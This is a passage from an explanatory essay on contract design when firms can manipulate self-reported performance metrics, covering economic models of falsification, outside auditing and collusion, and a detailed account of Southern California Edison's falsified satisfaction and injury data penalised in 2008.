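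A café, for example, might pay monthly rent of $2,000 plus 30 cents for each dollar of reported takings above $20,000. Its owner gains nothing by hiding takings below that threshold. Hiding a dollar above it saves only 30 cents, which isn't worthwhile if hiding it costs at least that much. The café has an incentive to understate its takings, whereas Northvale has an incentive to overstate its performance, but in both cases a flatter formula reduces the gain from a false figure.

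Beyer, Guttman and Marinovic (2014), in *Optimal Contracts with Performance Manipulation*, reach a similar conclusion about company managers. Their manager knows his own ability before being hired, and shareholders see only the earnings he reports. As in the model above, the costs of effort and of manipulation both rise with the square of the amount. The best contract ties his pay less closely to reported earnings than it would if he could not manipulate them. Each additional dollar of reported earnings also adds more to his pay when earnings are high than when they are low. In the model, stronger governance that makes manipulation more costly reduces manipulation and raises both output and the firm's value.

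Under both contracts, payment changes least at the bottom of the performance range. The usual utility formula fits this poorly, because it keeps payment constant around the target and beyond the caps, and applies the full rate in between.

### When some manipulation is worth tolerating

A payer need not eliminate manipulation. In the squared-cost model, some manipulation occurs even at the best rate, and Lacker and Weinberg accept that the best contract may involve falsification. Lauzier (2021), in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts*, finds that whether it does depends on how the cost of manipulation grows.

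Suppose a contract pays nothing for a low result, $10,000 for a medium one and $60,000 for a high one. The firm can overstate its result by one or two steps. The table shows its income if it overstates whenever doing so is profitable, under two assumptions about the cost of lying.

| True result | Contract pays | Income if each step costs $20,000 | Income if one step costs $20,000 and two cost $70,000 |
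|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Middling | $10,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| High | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

If each step of manipulation costs the same, the payer can offer $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000 for honest reports. The firm's income stays the same for each result, so it has the same reason to work, and it spends no money on manipulation. Lauzier proves that when costs are linear in this way, the best contract always prevents manipulation.

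This solution fails when the cost of lying rises with the size of the lie. The payer can still stop firms with middling results from lying by paying them $40,000. But a firm with a low result would then spend $20,000 to claim a middling one, so the payer would also have to offer $20,000 for low results. That would weaken the incentive to work, as would cutting the top payment. If middling results are rare, it may be cheaper to tolerate an occasional lie. Lauzier also reports an earlier finding by Crocker and Slemrod that, when small lies are cheap, only completely flat pay prevents all manipulation, and flat pay gives no incentive to work.

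Povel and Strobl (2022), in *Lying to Speak the Truth*, argue that manipulation can make a report more informative. In their model, a company's accounts sometimes show a bad result even though the manager has worked hard. Shareholders pay her according to both the report and the cash the company later earns. They can set the payments so that manipulating a bad result is worthwhile only for a manager who has worked hard, since she expects the cash to arrive. Shareholders may prefer this even if preventing manipulation would cost them nothing. However, when effort is very productive or manipulation greatly reduces the company's cash, the best contract prevents manipulation entirely.

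This argument is of limited use when the outcome is hard to observe. Povel and Strobl's shareholders eventually see the cash, but a regulator may never learn how long customers were really without power. Other models also suggest that tolerating manipulation can burden the measured party. In *Test Design Under Falsification*, Skreta and Perez-Richet find that the test that best serves the person relying on it can lead to falsification that places a large burden on the party tested. The case for tolerance is a good reason to reject a rule against ever paying for manipulable numbers, but it gives much less support to paying their full value.

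### What can replace the metric

The simplest alternative is *fixed terms*. A payer can agree a price for a service and decide later whether to renew the contract. It can also tie payments to a date instead of a milestone that one party declares, a choice that has arisen in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025), which studies contracts under which the payer must be able to prove a breach, finds that even small up-front costs, such as those of drafting, make it best to specify a limited number of contingencies. This favors fewer payment levels, but a contract with few levels can still have a large jump in pay at a threshold.

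*Rules about process* tell the company what to do. Northvale's regulator could require it to trim every tree near a line once every four years and keep a minimum number of repair crews on call. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that such rules can substitute for incentive pay when performance is hard to assess, because they make it harder to divert effort to something else. An inspector can look at a tree long after it was trimmed, whereas a power cut leaves little to inspect once it is over. But the regulator has to know which work prevents power cuts, and the company may keep following the rules even after it has found a better method.

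*Liability for harm* makes the firm pay those it injures. A customer whose frozen food spoils can bring her own evidence, so the firm no longer controls all the evidence. Liability can therefore create strong incentives without relying on a reported average. It works badly when harm is spread thinly over many people, when the cause is hard to prove, or when the firm could not afford to pay for the worst outcome. The firm may also hold the records that a victim needs.

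Publishing a number but leaving it out of the payment formula keeps it available to customers and managers. This reduces, but does not eliminate, the pressure to distort the number. Distortion of waiting times grew in New Zealand's emergency departments even though no payment depended on those times.

A payer can also split the work into separate jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be best to put easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the other tasks in a second job with weak incentives. Northvale's regulator might pay one contractor for each meter it replaces and give another a fixed fee to maintain the network. This helps only if the tasks can be separated and the payer can check how many meters were replaced.

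### Whether weak incentives buy weak performance

Critics object that smaller incentives produce worse results. In the model, effort equals the rate of pay, so offering a fifth of the full value gets a fifth of the effort, and removing the scheme reduces effort to zero.

One reply is that people do not stop working when bonuses end. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers will do a certain amount for a fixed wage and will divide it as the employer asks, so effort in the small model is best read as effort beyond that amount. The reply also depends on how easy manipulation is. When it is easy (*k* = 0.25), giving up the best scheme loses a surplus of only 0.1, compared with 0.4 when it is hard (*k* = 4). The case for tying little or no money to the numbers is therefore strong only where they are easy to alter, and a payer often does not know whether they are.

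A fixed price creates a harder problem, because it can itself be a strong incentive to cut costs. If Northvale's revenue is fixed and it saves $1 million by trimming fewer trees, it keeps the $1 million. Reliability penalties discourage such cuts, so removing them may shift effort away from reliability. Holmstrom and Milgrom's own theory predicts that when a contractor keeps the gains from one task, the payer may need stronger incentives for the others.

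The regulator could also weaken the incentive to save money, for example by reimbursing Northvale for the trees it actually trims. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite Laffont and Tirole's finding that concern for quality helps explain why buyers reimburse suppliers' costs. A tree contractor's invoice is easier to check than an average of outage minutes. But if customers pay the whole bill, Northvale has little reason to look for a cheaper contractor.

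## The case for having someone else do the measuring

A third group of critics would have someone other than the firm measure its performance. They argue that payers weaken incentives only because the firm can alter the measurements, so a payer who gets them from someone else can pay the full value of good performance. That payer also doesn't need to prove that the firm lied, because it never relied on the firm's report.

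The small model of effort and manipulation puts a value on this. The surplus there is 0.5 if the firm cannot alter the number and *k*/(2(1 + *k*)) at the best rate if it can, where *k* measures how expensive manipulation is. An outside measurer is therefore worth up to

0.5 − *k*/(2(1 + *k*)) = 1/(2(1 + *k*)).

That comes to 0.4 when manipulation is easy (*k* = 0.25) and 0.1 when it is hard (*k* = 4), so a payer should be willing to spend four times as much on outside measurement in the first case.

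An outside measurer does not solve Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of unmeasured work. Even a perfect count of outage minutes gives Northvale Electric's crews no reason to inspect poles. Full-value pay is safe only if the measured task does not take effort away from other important tasks.

### Four ways to bring in an outsider

| Arrangement | Who picks the measurer | Who pays | Who supplies the raw data |
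|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the firm | The firm | The firm | The firm |
| Auditor assigned to the firm | The payer, often by lot | All the firms, through a common fund | Mostly the firm |
| Regulator's own sampling | The regulator | Taxpayers, or firms through a levy | The regulator's staff |
| Instruments or tests that anyone can rerun | Anyone who wants to check | Whoever runs the test | The instrument or the published test |

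Suppose Northvale hires an accounting firm for $200,000 a year and gives it the outage log. The accountants can read the log far more closely than the regulator could, but they want Northvale to hire them again. If all electricity companies pay into a fund and the regulator picks an auditor at random, the auditor's income no longer depends on pleasing Northvale. But the auditor still works from Northvale's log and may never find a power cut that nobody logged. Who hires the checker also matters for the private bodies that some US bills would have licensed to check AI developers' safety claims.

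The regulator could instead put small recorders in a sample of homes to register when the supply fails. It would then no longer need the log. If it also published the recorders' design and readings, any customer could plug in her own recorder and compare the results.

Real schemes often mix these arrangements. Skreta and Perez-Richet cite the American system for car emissions, in which manufacturers do most of the testing at their own facilities, while the Environmental Protection Agency audits the data and retests some vehicles.

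### Collusion between the measurer and the measured

An outsider's measurement is useful only if the outsider reports what she finds. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studied organisations with a principal at the top, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who reports on the agent. In his example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and an engineer inspects a sample. The owner can see that the pieces arrived but not whether they are faulty.

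If the owner can see every payment, he can pay the engineer a fixed salary, which gives her no reason to lie, and tie the worker's pay to her report. But if the worker can secretly reward the engineer, both gain when she understates the faults and they share the extra pay, so the owner learns nothing from her report. In this extreme case, he would do better not to employ her.

Tirole expects most secret rewards to take some form other than money. A company might offer an auditor consulting work or a later job. A company that hires its own auditor can reward the auditor openly by renewing the contract. As evidence that supervisors side with the people they supervise, Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found it very hard to get information from foremen in a Paris accounting office and the French tobacco monopoly.

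Northvale saves $6 million if it reports 112 minutes when the truth is 124. It can therefore offer an auditor anything up to $6 million to confirm the lower figure. Let *q* be the chance that someone exposes them, *F* the company's fine and *L* what the auditor would lose. If Northvale must also repay its gain *G* when caught, the two of them together gain nothing on average when

*F* + *L* ≥ *G*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

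This is the honest-reporting condition for a single firm, with the auditor's losses added to the fine. If *q* is 20 per cent, the penalties must total $24 million. If the law caps Northvale's fine at $9 million, the auditor must stand to lose the other $15 million. A large accounting firm might have that much at risk, but an auditor working alone probably would not.

Liability for false audits and the threat of losing a licence both raise *L*. Random assignment makes it harder to arrange a deal, because the company can't choose a lenient auditor or promise her work the following year.

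*Rotation* limits how long an auditor works with the same company. Tirole argues that long relationships help people keep to secret bargains, and he suggests this is one reason organisations use consulting firms and move civil servants between posts. The drawback is that every new auditor has to learn what Northvale's log entries mean.

*Rechecks* raise *q*, but their effect depends on what the second auditor does. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who misreports what she found from one who takes a payment beforehand to stop looking. A second auditor who only reads the first one's file may catch the misreporting, but if the first auditor never looked, the file contains nothing to contradict the report. The second auditor then has to repeat some of the measurements to catch the first. Researchers have tested several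 of these safeguards together on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

A payer can also reward the supervisor for being right. Tirole notes that if the owner eventually sees some result related to quality, he can tie the engineer's pay to it to give her a reason to be strict. Northvale's regulator might reduce an auditor's fee when customers complain of power cuts she missed.

Collusion weakens the claim that outside measurement makes strong incentives safe, because a higher rate of pay also lets the company afford a larger bribe. Tirole concludes that the possibility of collusion considerably restricts which incentive schemes can work. He also predicts that organisations will rely on impersonal rules and leave the people in the middle less discretion, which would give an auditor less to offer in return for a bribe.

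### Designing a test when the tested party can cheat

Even an honest tester can get a false result if the firm tampers with what she tests. Some carmakers installed "defeat devices", software that made a car run cleaner during an emissions test than on the road. An independent laboratory running the same test would have gotten the same false result.

Skreta and Perez-Richet ask what test a payer should use in that situation. In their model, the payer announces a test and then approves or rejects what the firm submits. The firm always wants approval and can falsify the test's input at a cost, which may include the price of the device, expected fines and damage to its reputation.

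Their simplest case has two types. Suppose a manufacturer submits 100 car models, 30 clean and 70 dirty. Each clean model approved benefits the public by $2 million, and each dirty one approved costs it $2 million. The manufacturer gains $10 million from each approval and has to spend $4 million to make a dirty model look clean.

A perfectly accurate test fails here. If the regulator approved every model that tested clean, the manufacturer would spend $4 million to get each dirty model through the test and gain $10 million. All 100 models would pass, and the public would lose $80 million. A regulator who foresees this ignores the test and approves nothing.

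The best test approves a random 40 per cent of the models that look clean and rejects the rest. Faking then brings a 40 per cent chance of $10 million, or $4 million on average, which is no more than faking costs, so the manufacturer has no reason to do it. The regulator approves 12 clean models on average, and the public gains $24 million, compared with $60 million if faking were impossible.

| Cost of faking one model | Share of clean-looking models approved | Public benefit |
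|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | $0 |
| $2 million | 20% | $12 million |
| $4 million | 40% | $24 million |
| $8 million | 80% | $48 million |
| $10 million or more | 100% | $60 million |

In this example, each extra $1 million in the cost of faking, up to $10 million, is worth $6 million to the public, whether the increase comes from fines, rechecks or a test that is harder to fool.

The main result, for cars that range from very clean to very dirty, is that the payer should set a pass mark stricter than the standard it really wants and let firms that meet the real standard exaggerate enough to pass. Suppose the legal limit is 100 grams of pollutant, approval is still worth $10 million, and each gram removed from a reading by cheating costs $1 million. If the pass mark is 100 grams, cars emitting between 100 and 110 grams will cheat and pass. If it is 90 grams, a car emitting 97 can cheat and pass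 for $7 million, but one emitting 105 would have to spend $15 million, so the cars that pass are exactly those within the legal limit.

Skreta and Perez-Richet call the cheating by legal cars "productive falsification", and show that the best tests require it when there is a continuous range of types. Because of it, the tested party may lose more than half of what it would have gained if nobody could falsify. In this example, making cheating harder reduces the waste. If cheating cost $2 million a gram, the regulator could move the pass mark to 95, and cars emitting between 90 and 95 would pass honestly.

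When cheating is cheaper, even the strictest pass mark cannot separate all the legal cars from the illegal ones. The payer then has to approve some illegal cars at random so that their makers do not cheat. If cheating is cheaper still, the payer also has to reject some legal cars.

A payer might reasonably object to a test that relies on cheating. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2020, Skreta and Perez-Richet also work out the best test that nobody has a reason to cheat. They suggest that society may prefer this test, partly because cheating may encourage more cheating. It is also strictly better for the firm, but the payer gives up some accuracy.

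Detecting cheating changes the result considerably, even when the payer cannot tell which models the firm faked. Suppose faking costs nothing, but the regulator can see how much of it took place. The regulator designs a test with three grades. On average, 20 of the 30 clean models get "clean" and 10 get "unclear", while 10 of the 70 dirty models get "unclear" and 60 get "dirty". The "unclear" group is half clean and half dirty, so approving it neither helps nor harms the public. The regulator approves these 20 models along with the 20 graded "clean", for a total of 40 approvals.

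If the manufacturer fakes any models, dirty ones outnumber clean ones in the "unclear" group, and the regulator rejects the whole group. The manufacturer can then get at most 40 approvals, all in the "clean" group, by faking 30 dirty models. It gains nothing by cheating, and the public gets $40 million of the possible $60 million. If faking were hidden and still free, the public would get nothing. Skreta and Perez-Richet prove that, in the two-type case, the best test with detection gives the payer at least half of what it would get if falsification were impossible. A payer who can commit to rejecting everything whenever it detects cheating gets the full amount.

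### Objections to outside measurement

**Outsiders know less.** Northvale's engineers know which log entries are test switchings and which are real power cuts. An outsider can confuse the two even when both sides are honest. Defenders of outside measurement reply that the payer can choose a measure that needs less interpretation, such as whether a kitchen socket has power.

Outsiders may also need time to learn how good someone's performance is. In Cetemen and Dilmé's *Dynamic Test Design* (2026), an employer keeps a worker on probation and can test, hire or fire him at any moment, while a bad worker can put effort into imitating a good one. The need to deter imitation limits how intensively the employer can test. She either makes the right decision after a delay that lowers her payoff or decides at once and risks a mistake. A regulator that has to set a payment every year may not be able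 to wait.

Outsiders cost more, and the usual reply is that they can measure a sample. Suppose the minutes without power vary between households with a standard deviation of 300. Recorders in 2,000 homes would then give an average with a standard error (the typical size of a sampling mistake) of 300/√2,000, or about 6.7 minutes. At $500,000 a minute, Northvale's payment would typically be off by about $3.4 million. Reducing the standard error to 2 minutes would take 22,500 recorders, and in practice more, because neighbours lose power together. Such errors average out over many years, unlike a company's steady exaggeration, but a payer that wants strong incentives still needs a large sample to keep its payments from mostly reflecting chance.

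An outside regulator can be captured, which means it comes to share the interests of the industry it measures. It may also, as Goodhart observed, want to show that it has met its own targets. Publishing the readings and the method helps, because another measurer can then expose readings that are too generous.

However, if anyone can rerun a test, the measured party can rehearse it before the official run, much as the contractors in Texarkana taught pupils the answers. A payer can keep the questions or locations secret until afterwards and choose new ones each time, though this makes it harder to compare last year's test with this year's.

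**Outsiders still depend on the firm.** An auditor reads the company's log, and a laboratory tests the car that the company delivers. If Northvale learns which streets have the recorders, it can send repair crews there first, and accurate readings from those homes will give a misleading picture of service elsewhere. Defenders answer that the regulator can move the recorders without notice, or buy cars from ordinary dealers and test them on the road. These measures make cheating more expensive, though not impossible, and in the two-type example that was enough to improve the result.

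### Where the three views part

The three camps could accept most of this theory and still disagree about what a payer should do, because they expect different facts.

The case for a separate measurer depends partly on how common distortion is. If few firms alter their numbers even when they would profit from it, occasional audits are enough, and a separate system would mostly repeat measurements that firms already make honestly. If distortion is widespread and easy, the payer has more reason to weaken the incentives or find another measurer.

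There is also disagreement about whether audits work. If auditors prove few lies, lying is more profitable than honesty unless fines are larger than the law may allow. The success of audits depends partly on auditors' skill and partly on whether they report what they find.

Outsiders can probably measure the outcomes of some services but not others. A recorder can detect a power cut, but it is less clear what instrument could show that a social programme has made a family better off. Where no outsider can produce a usable number at an affordable cost, the payer must either audit the firm's own figures or tie less money to them.

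Even a payer who prefers audits or weak incentives needs an outside measurement at least once, because the firm's own figures cannot show whether the reported results are real. Cutting strong payments would harm the people the service is for if those payments produce large improvements along with some exaggeration, but it would lose little if they mostly produce better-looking reports.

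## How far the numbers are distorted: Southern California Edison, 1997 to 2003

Southern California Edison, which supplies electricity to about 13 million people, collected or claimed $83 million in rewards for customer satisfaction and employee safety for the years 1997 to 2003. Its staff had falsified some of the figures behind those rewards and never recorded others. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Regarding Performance Based Ratemaking (PBR), Finding Violations of PBR Standards* (2008) describes the reward scheme, the misreporting, and why the company thought it made little difference.

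The commission regulates the state's private utilities. By the mid-1990s it thought basing their prices on their costs had become too complicated, and it wanted to give managers more freedom without letting service or safety decline. It therefore set Edison three incentives, tied to customer satisfaction, employee injuries and reliability of supply.

### The formulas

A survey firm asked customers to rate Edison's service from 1 ("completely dissatisfied") to 5 ("completely satisfied"), or 5+ if they were delighted. The formula used the percentage who answered 5 or 5+, so a 4 ("somewhat satisfied") did not help the company. It averaged this percentage over four areas: planning (the staff who design new and altered connections), telephone centres, business offices, and field work, which included meter reading. The target was 64 per cent, with a dead band of three points either way. Each point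 beyond the band was worth $2 million, up to $10 million a year.

Suppose the share of customers giving a top score in one year is 74 per cent for planning, 70 per cent for the telephone centres, 72 per cent for field work and 68 per cent for the offices. The average is 71 per cent, four points above the band, so the reward is $8 million. If the true planning figure is 66 per cent, the average should be 69 per cent and the reward $4 million. Exaggerating one department's score by eight points therefore earns the company an extra $4 million. Edison also lost its whole reward and paid a penalty if fewer than 56 per cent of customers in any area gave a top score.

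The injury formula counted injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. It included first-aid cases, such as a bandaged cut, as well as the more serious "recordable" injuries that employers must log by law. The commission based the first target, 13.0, on Edison's records for 1987 to 1993, with a dead band of 0.3 on either side. Rates below that band earned rewards, and Edison's rewards came to $5 million for each year of the scheme, apparently the maximum.

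The commission reset the injury target to 9.8 in 2002 and to 8.6 in 2003, each time using the latest seven years of data. Unreported injuries would have made these targets stricter. For example, a company whose true rate stays at 13.0 but which reports 10.0 for seven years would earn rewards throughout, and its target would then fall to 10.0. Honestly reporting 13.0 would now bring a penalty. To earn another reward, the company would have to report a figure below 9.7, either by leaving out more injuries than before or by preventing some. The commission also raised the satisfaction target to 69 per cent in 2002, using the average of nine years of survey results.

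The first injury target, 13.0, was also too low because Edison had never collected all its first-aid cases. If the company had kept missing the same share of cases, the errors in the target and in its later results would have roughly cancelled out. It could therefore earn a reward without any real improvement only if its records became less complete.

### How employees changed the scores

Edison's managers called a range of practices "selling the survey". Planners gave customers pens, golf balls and coffee cups printed with a slogan about 5+ satisfaction. They told customers that a survey firm might call, explained the scale and said they hoped for a 5+. Management approved all of this. Some planners went further and said that anything below a 5 was a failing grade or would get them into trouble. According to one supervisor, a customer might hear about the survey up to eight times during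 a project.

Edison's director of planning pointed out that only top scores counted, and that customers could hardly have guessed this. He had a point, since a fully satisfied customer who gives a 4 because they misunderstand the scale makes the survey less accurate. But a customer who gives a 5 to keep a planner out of trouble is no longer rating the service. The commission's staff thought that only the survey firm should have explained the scale.

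Planners could also keep an unhappy customer out of the survey. Edison's investigators found that some planners left the telephone number blank, typed letters in its place, scrambled the digits or swapped the last few. Several marked a swapped number by entering 98 or 99 in the extension field. Others entered a number belonging to a relative, a colleague or themselves, or used a list of customers who could be relied on for a 5+. Entering a false number is falsification, but planners also selected among real contacts. When a building project had several, they looked for a satisfied one. One planner recalled managers agreeing that the person laying the sprinklers would do, since he was involved in the project.

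Meter readers could do the same thing more easily. Each was supposed to press a button on a handheld device after any memorable conversation with a customer, good or bad, and the survey firm could call only the customers recorded this way. A meter reader visited 400 to 500 meters a day and met a customer at about 5 per cent of them, so he had 20 to 25 encounters a day to choose from. Edison had no practical way to check which ones he had left out, so it offered to refund all $2.4 million of the rewards that came from meter reading.

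An independent company, Maritz Research, ran the survey. Twice a month Edison sent it a random selection of planning orders, and Maritz removed duplicates, recently surveyed customers and unusable telephone numbers before making its calls. The commission did not accuse Maritz of changing answers, but it called the survey invalid because Edison's employees had tampered with the contacts before Maritz received them. Maritz's screening even helped the planners keep customers out of the survey, because they knew that a toll-free number, for example, would get a customer rejected.

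### Injuries that nobody recorded

Edison's annual filings gave these totals for the whole company.

| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-aid cases | 511 | 320 | 227 | 174 | 96 | 72 |
| Recordable injuries | 702 | 684 | 586 | 457 | 413 | 299 |
| Total | 1,213 | 1,004 | 813 | 631 | 509 | 371 |

Minor cuts and sprains are normally far more common than serious injuries, yet Edison reported fewer minor injuries than serious ones every year. The commission's staff cited Heinrich's triangle, a rule of thumb that about 300 minor injuries occur for every 29 recordable ones. By that rule, Edison's 299 recordable injuries in 2002 imply about 3,100 first-aid cases, but the company reported 72. Records from one site, Mohave, contained 185 first-aid cases for 2002 that the company's total omitted.

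Much of this was neglect. Edison never set up a system to collect all first-aid cases, and the manager who developed the incentive testified that he had no clear definition of first aid in mind. The company argued that the measure had been unsuitable from the start, because nobody could make more than 12,000 employees report every plaster and ice pack. The commission replied that Edison had agreed to the measure, had proposed no changes at a mid-term review, and had kept claiming the rewards. The commission's staff also argued that incomplete records had put employees at risk, since minor injuries can warn a company of unsafe conditions before someone is badly hurt.

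Edison also undercounted recordable injuries. An internal audit found more than 100 missing from the 1998 log, so the 8 per cent fall Edison had reported was in fact a rise of at least 4 per cent. Some supervisors discouraged employees from reporting injuries or tolerated ways of avoiding a report. Employees treated themselves, saw their own doctors instead of the company's, or took time off as sick leave or holiday. Some safety bonuses went to whole groups and grew during an injury-free streak, so reporting a sprain could cost an employee's workmates money.

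Edison's investigators found that employees and their managers cared most about the safety goal in Results Sharing, the company's own bonus programme. By 1999, the programme could pay a unionized employee about $3,600 a year. The company argued that most of the planners who altered contact data had never heard of the commission's scheme and were only trying to keep their scores high. Results Sharing began in 1995, two years before the commission's incentives, so some of the distortion might have happened without them. A regulator that looks only at its own rewards can miss much of the pressure on the people who enter the data.

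### Two anonymous letters

On 11 March 2003, more than six years after the scheme began, an Edison senior vice-president received an anonymous letter alleging that planners were giving the survey firm false contact numbers and that management knew. The company's internal auditors began a review two days later and concluded that any problems were inadvertent.

A second anonymous letter, which arrived on 4 November, alleged that managers had implicitly told planners to enter wrong numbers or friendly contacts, and that senior executives knew. Edison then hired outside lawyers and began a new investigation. The company informed the commission in March 2004, and by April investigators had interviewed about 258 employees. In June the company reported that at least 36 people in the planning organisation had engaged in deliberate misconduct and that others probably had too. Edison dismissed one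 employee, suspended seven without pay and reprimanded eleven.

Edison and the commission had earlier chances to notice the problems. Edison's auditors examined its records of recordable injuries in 1998, 1999 and 2001, but they did not learn until the later investigation that first-aid cases affected the rewards. By mid-2002, planning managers knew that Maritz was rejecting over a third of the telephone numbers it received. The commission allowed the rewards for 1997 to 2000 even though it had Edison's annual injury totals, which included implausibly few first-aid cases.

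How much managers knew was the most contested question. One planning supervisor recalled a senior manager saying that customers who disliked Edison would not get a phone call, and planners recalled the same manager telling them to do whatever it took to get good scores. Edison answered that only a handful of the hundreds of people interviewed had made such accusations, and that nobody had corroborated them. But a former vice-president had told the company's lawyers that he was sure every planner had slipped a digit at some point. The commission found overwhelming evidence that management knew.

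### Whether the cheating changed the result

Edison accepted that planners had cheated but argued that this hardly affected the scores. In 2002 it sent 83,791 orders to Maritz, which completed 1,357 surveys, or 1.6 per cent. Planners could not know whom Maritz would call, so they would have had to alter about 62 records to affect one survey. In the cases Edison could trace, the numbers marked 98 or 99 had removed at most three or four surveys a year, and employees' own numbers had produced nine false surveys.

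The company also hired experts, including Richard Berk, a statistician, and Andrew Morrison. Berk compared planners known to have altered data with other planners and found no evidence that they had materially changed the scores. Morrison ran a field test in 2006 in which customers heard one of three scripts at the end of a phone call. Mentioning 5+ service, or saying that less than a 5 was a failing score, made no statistically significant difference to the ratings. Edison added that scores had not fallen noticeably in 2004 and 2005, after it stopped the practices, and that understaffed offices had received lower scores, as they should if the survey was measuring real service.

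The California Public Utilities Commission rejected this case, mainly because of the timing. About half the experienced planners had retired in 1996, leaving 116 planners in 1997, down from roughly 250, just as construction was picking up. Yet the share of planning customers who gave top scores was well above its 1994 and 1995 level of about 75 per cent from 1998 to 2000. The commission could see no reasonable explanation except manipulation and wrote that "no theoretical analysis can make the facts evaporate." It dismissed the field test because one mild request from a stranger on the telephone is unlike repeated requests from a planner the customer knows, during an expensive building project.

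Edison's point about the 1.6 per cent is weaker than it looks, because a random sample from a doctored list is as biased as the list. Suppose 75 of every 100 planning customers would give a top score, and planners hide a quarter of the other 25. About 94 customers remain, and 80 per cent of them would give a top score. Maritz should therefore get a result of about 80 per cent whether it calls all of them or one in sixty. The five-point increase in planning would raise the average for the four areas by 1.25 points, worth $2.5 million in a year when Edison was within the reward range.

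Planners would have had to hide about 6 per cent of orders to do this. Edison's analysts looked for innocent explanations for the numbers that Maritz had rejected, and in 2002 they found none for 7,694 of them, equal to about 9 per cent of the orders sent. They also counted records with no contact details as explained, although leaving the field blank was one of the known ways to hide a customer. This doesn't prove that the missing customers were unhappy, but an effect of several points is possible. Berk's comparison cannot rule one out either, because if most planners cheated, he was comparing those whom Edison had caught with others who had cheated undetected.

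The commission's reasoning has gaps as well. It took low scores from understaffed offices as a sign of even more cheating elsewhere, though it would presumably have held high scores from those offices against Edison too. It also did not directly answer the point that scores stayed high after 2003. Edison had 296 planners by 2004, so better service may have replaced the cheating. The evidence supports the finding that the scores were unreliable, but it does not show how much they were exaggerated, and the commission itself thought the true results were impossible to reconstruct.

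### The $146 million

The figure in the headline of the California Public Utilities Commission's 2008 press release, *CPUC Penalizes Edison $146 Million for Falsifying Data*, combined three kinds of money.

| | Refund to customers | Claim given up | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer satisfaction | $28.0 million | $20 million | |
| Injuries | $20.0 million | $15 million | |
| Results Sharing | $32.7 million | | |
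| Violations of state law and commission rules | | | $30 million |
| Total | $80.7 million | $35 million | $30 million |

Edison had never received the $35 million, so the decision cost it $110.7 million plus interest on the refunds.

The Results Sharing refund arose because customers pay for employees' bonuses through their electricity bills. The commission had based the allowance for 2003 to 2005 on the bonuses Edison paid in 1999 and 2000. Those bonuses depended partly on the same satisfaction scores and injury counts, so the bad data raised customers' bills a second time.

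The commission made Edison refund all of its customer satisfaction rewards, although Edison and the commission's investigators had both proposed refunding only 30 per cent. That was the share attributed to planning and meter reading, the only areas the investigators had examined. The commission reasoned that the whole process was tainted and that a company that had falsified data should not keep the rest. The telephone centres also had scripts that mentioned the score Edison wanted.

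But the commission refused to make Edison pay the penalties that the formulas set for poor performance. Its investigators wanted the maximum, arguing that Edison had destroyed the evidence of how it had performed. The commission considered that too speculative. The injury figures show how hard it is to estimate the true results. Edison had some 12,000 employees, so its reported total for 2002 works out at about 3 injuries per 200,000 hours, far below the target of 9.8. Adding the first-aid cases that Heinrich's triangle implies would raise the rate to about 28, but complete records would also have raised the target. The ruling also means that a company hiding poor results may only lose its rewards and pay a fine, and avoid the penalties that accurate figures would have brought.

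### How likely detection had to be

The commission wanted the fine to make false reporting "very risky". The honest-reporting condition, which compares the gain from a lie with the expected loss from being caught, gives a rough check of whether it did. Edison received $80.7 million and, once caught, had to return it and pay another $30 million. A company that expected the same treatment would profit on average from false reports unless its chance of being caught was at least about 73 per cent (80.7/110.7).

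This calculation assumes that the company would have earned none of the $80.7 million with honest figures, although it might have earned some. It also assumes that the company cares only about its average gain, can foresee the fine, and loses nothing through legal costs or bad publicity. It leaves out interest, which roughly offsets the benefit of holding the money. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

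| Assumption | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| All $80.7 million ill-gotten, fine of $30 million | 73% |
| Honest figures would have earned half of the $80.7 million | 36% |
| An undetected company also collects the $35 million in pending claims | 79% |
| Fine of $2.5 million, as Edison proposed | 97% |
| Fine of $102.2 million, the most the commission's investigators sought | 44% |

If honest figures would have brought penalties, the gain from hiding them was larger than $80.7 million and the necessary probability is higher still.

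Nobody knows the real probability of detection, but 73 per cent looks high for a scheme like this one. The falsification went on for years before anyone wrote to the company about it, and the first review then found nothing deliberate.

The commission said that violations this severe justified a fine towards the upper end of the legal range. It imposed a smaller fine because Edison had investigated thoroughly, waived its legal privilege over interview notes and reported the problem itself. The commission did not want a larger fine to discourage other companies from doing the same.

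### The reliability data, and other companies

A second phase covered the third incentive, for reliability of supply. An anonymous letter in June 2004 had suggested that employees were manipulating those numbers too, but Edison maintained that they were sound. The parties settled before any hearing. Under the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting the Performance-Based Ratemaking Phase 2 Settlement Agreement* (2009), Edison credited customers with $4 million and dropped a claim for another $2 million, but kept the $8 million it had received for 1997 to 2000. It also agreed not to propose another satisfaction or injury incentive until its 2018 rate case. The commission made no finding on whether the reliability data were false, and the settlement ruled out any award to a whistleblower.

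For 1997 to 2000, the reliability incentive paid Edison $8 million out of a possible $72 million. The satisfaction incentive paid $28 million out of $40 million, and the injury incentive apparently paid its full $20 million. Edison therefore earned a much larger share of the possible payment on satisfaction and injuries, the two measures that proved unreliable. This could be because employees could alter those measures more easily, but the reliability targets may simply have been harder to meet.

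Edison was a large company with internal auditors, a regulator and an outside survey firm, yet the distortion lasted for years. This one case doesn't show how often that happens. It became public because of anonymous letters, and the commission's decision contains no comparable evidence about other utilities. If nine in ten such schemes come to light, few remain undiscovered, but if only one in ten does, there are about nine undiscovered schemes for each known one. The count of 36 employees whom Edison identified doesn't establish the rate within the company either, because its own investigators expected that there were more. Estimating how common distortion is would require checking many firms chosen without regard to suspicion.

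## Whether audits keep self-reported numbers honest

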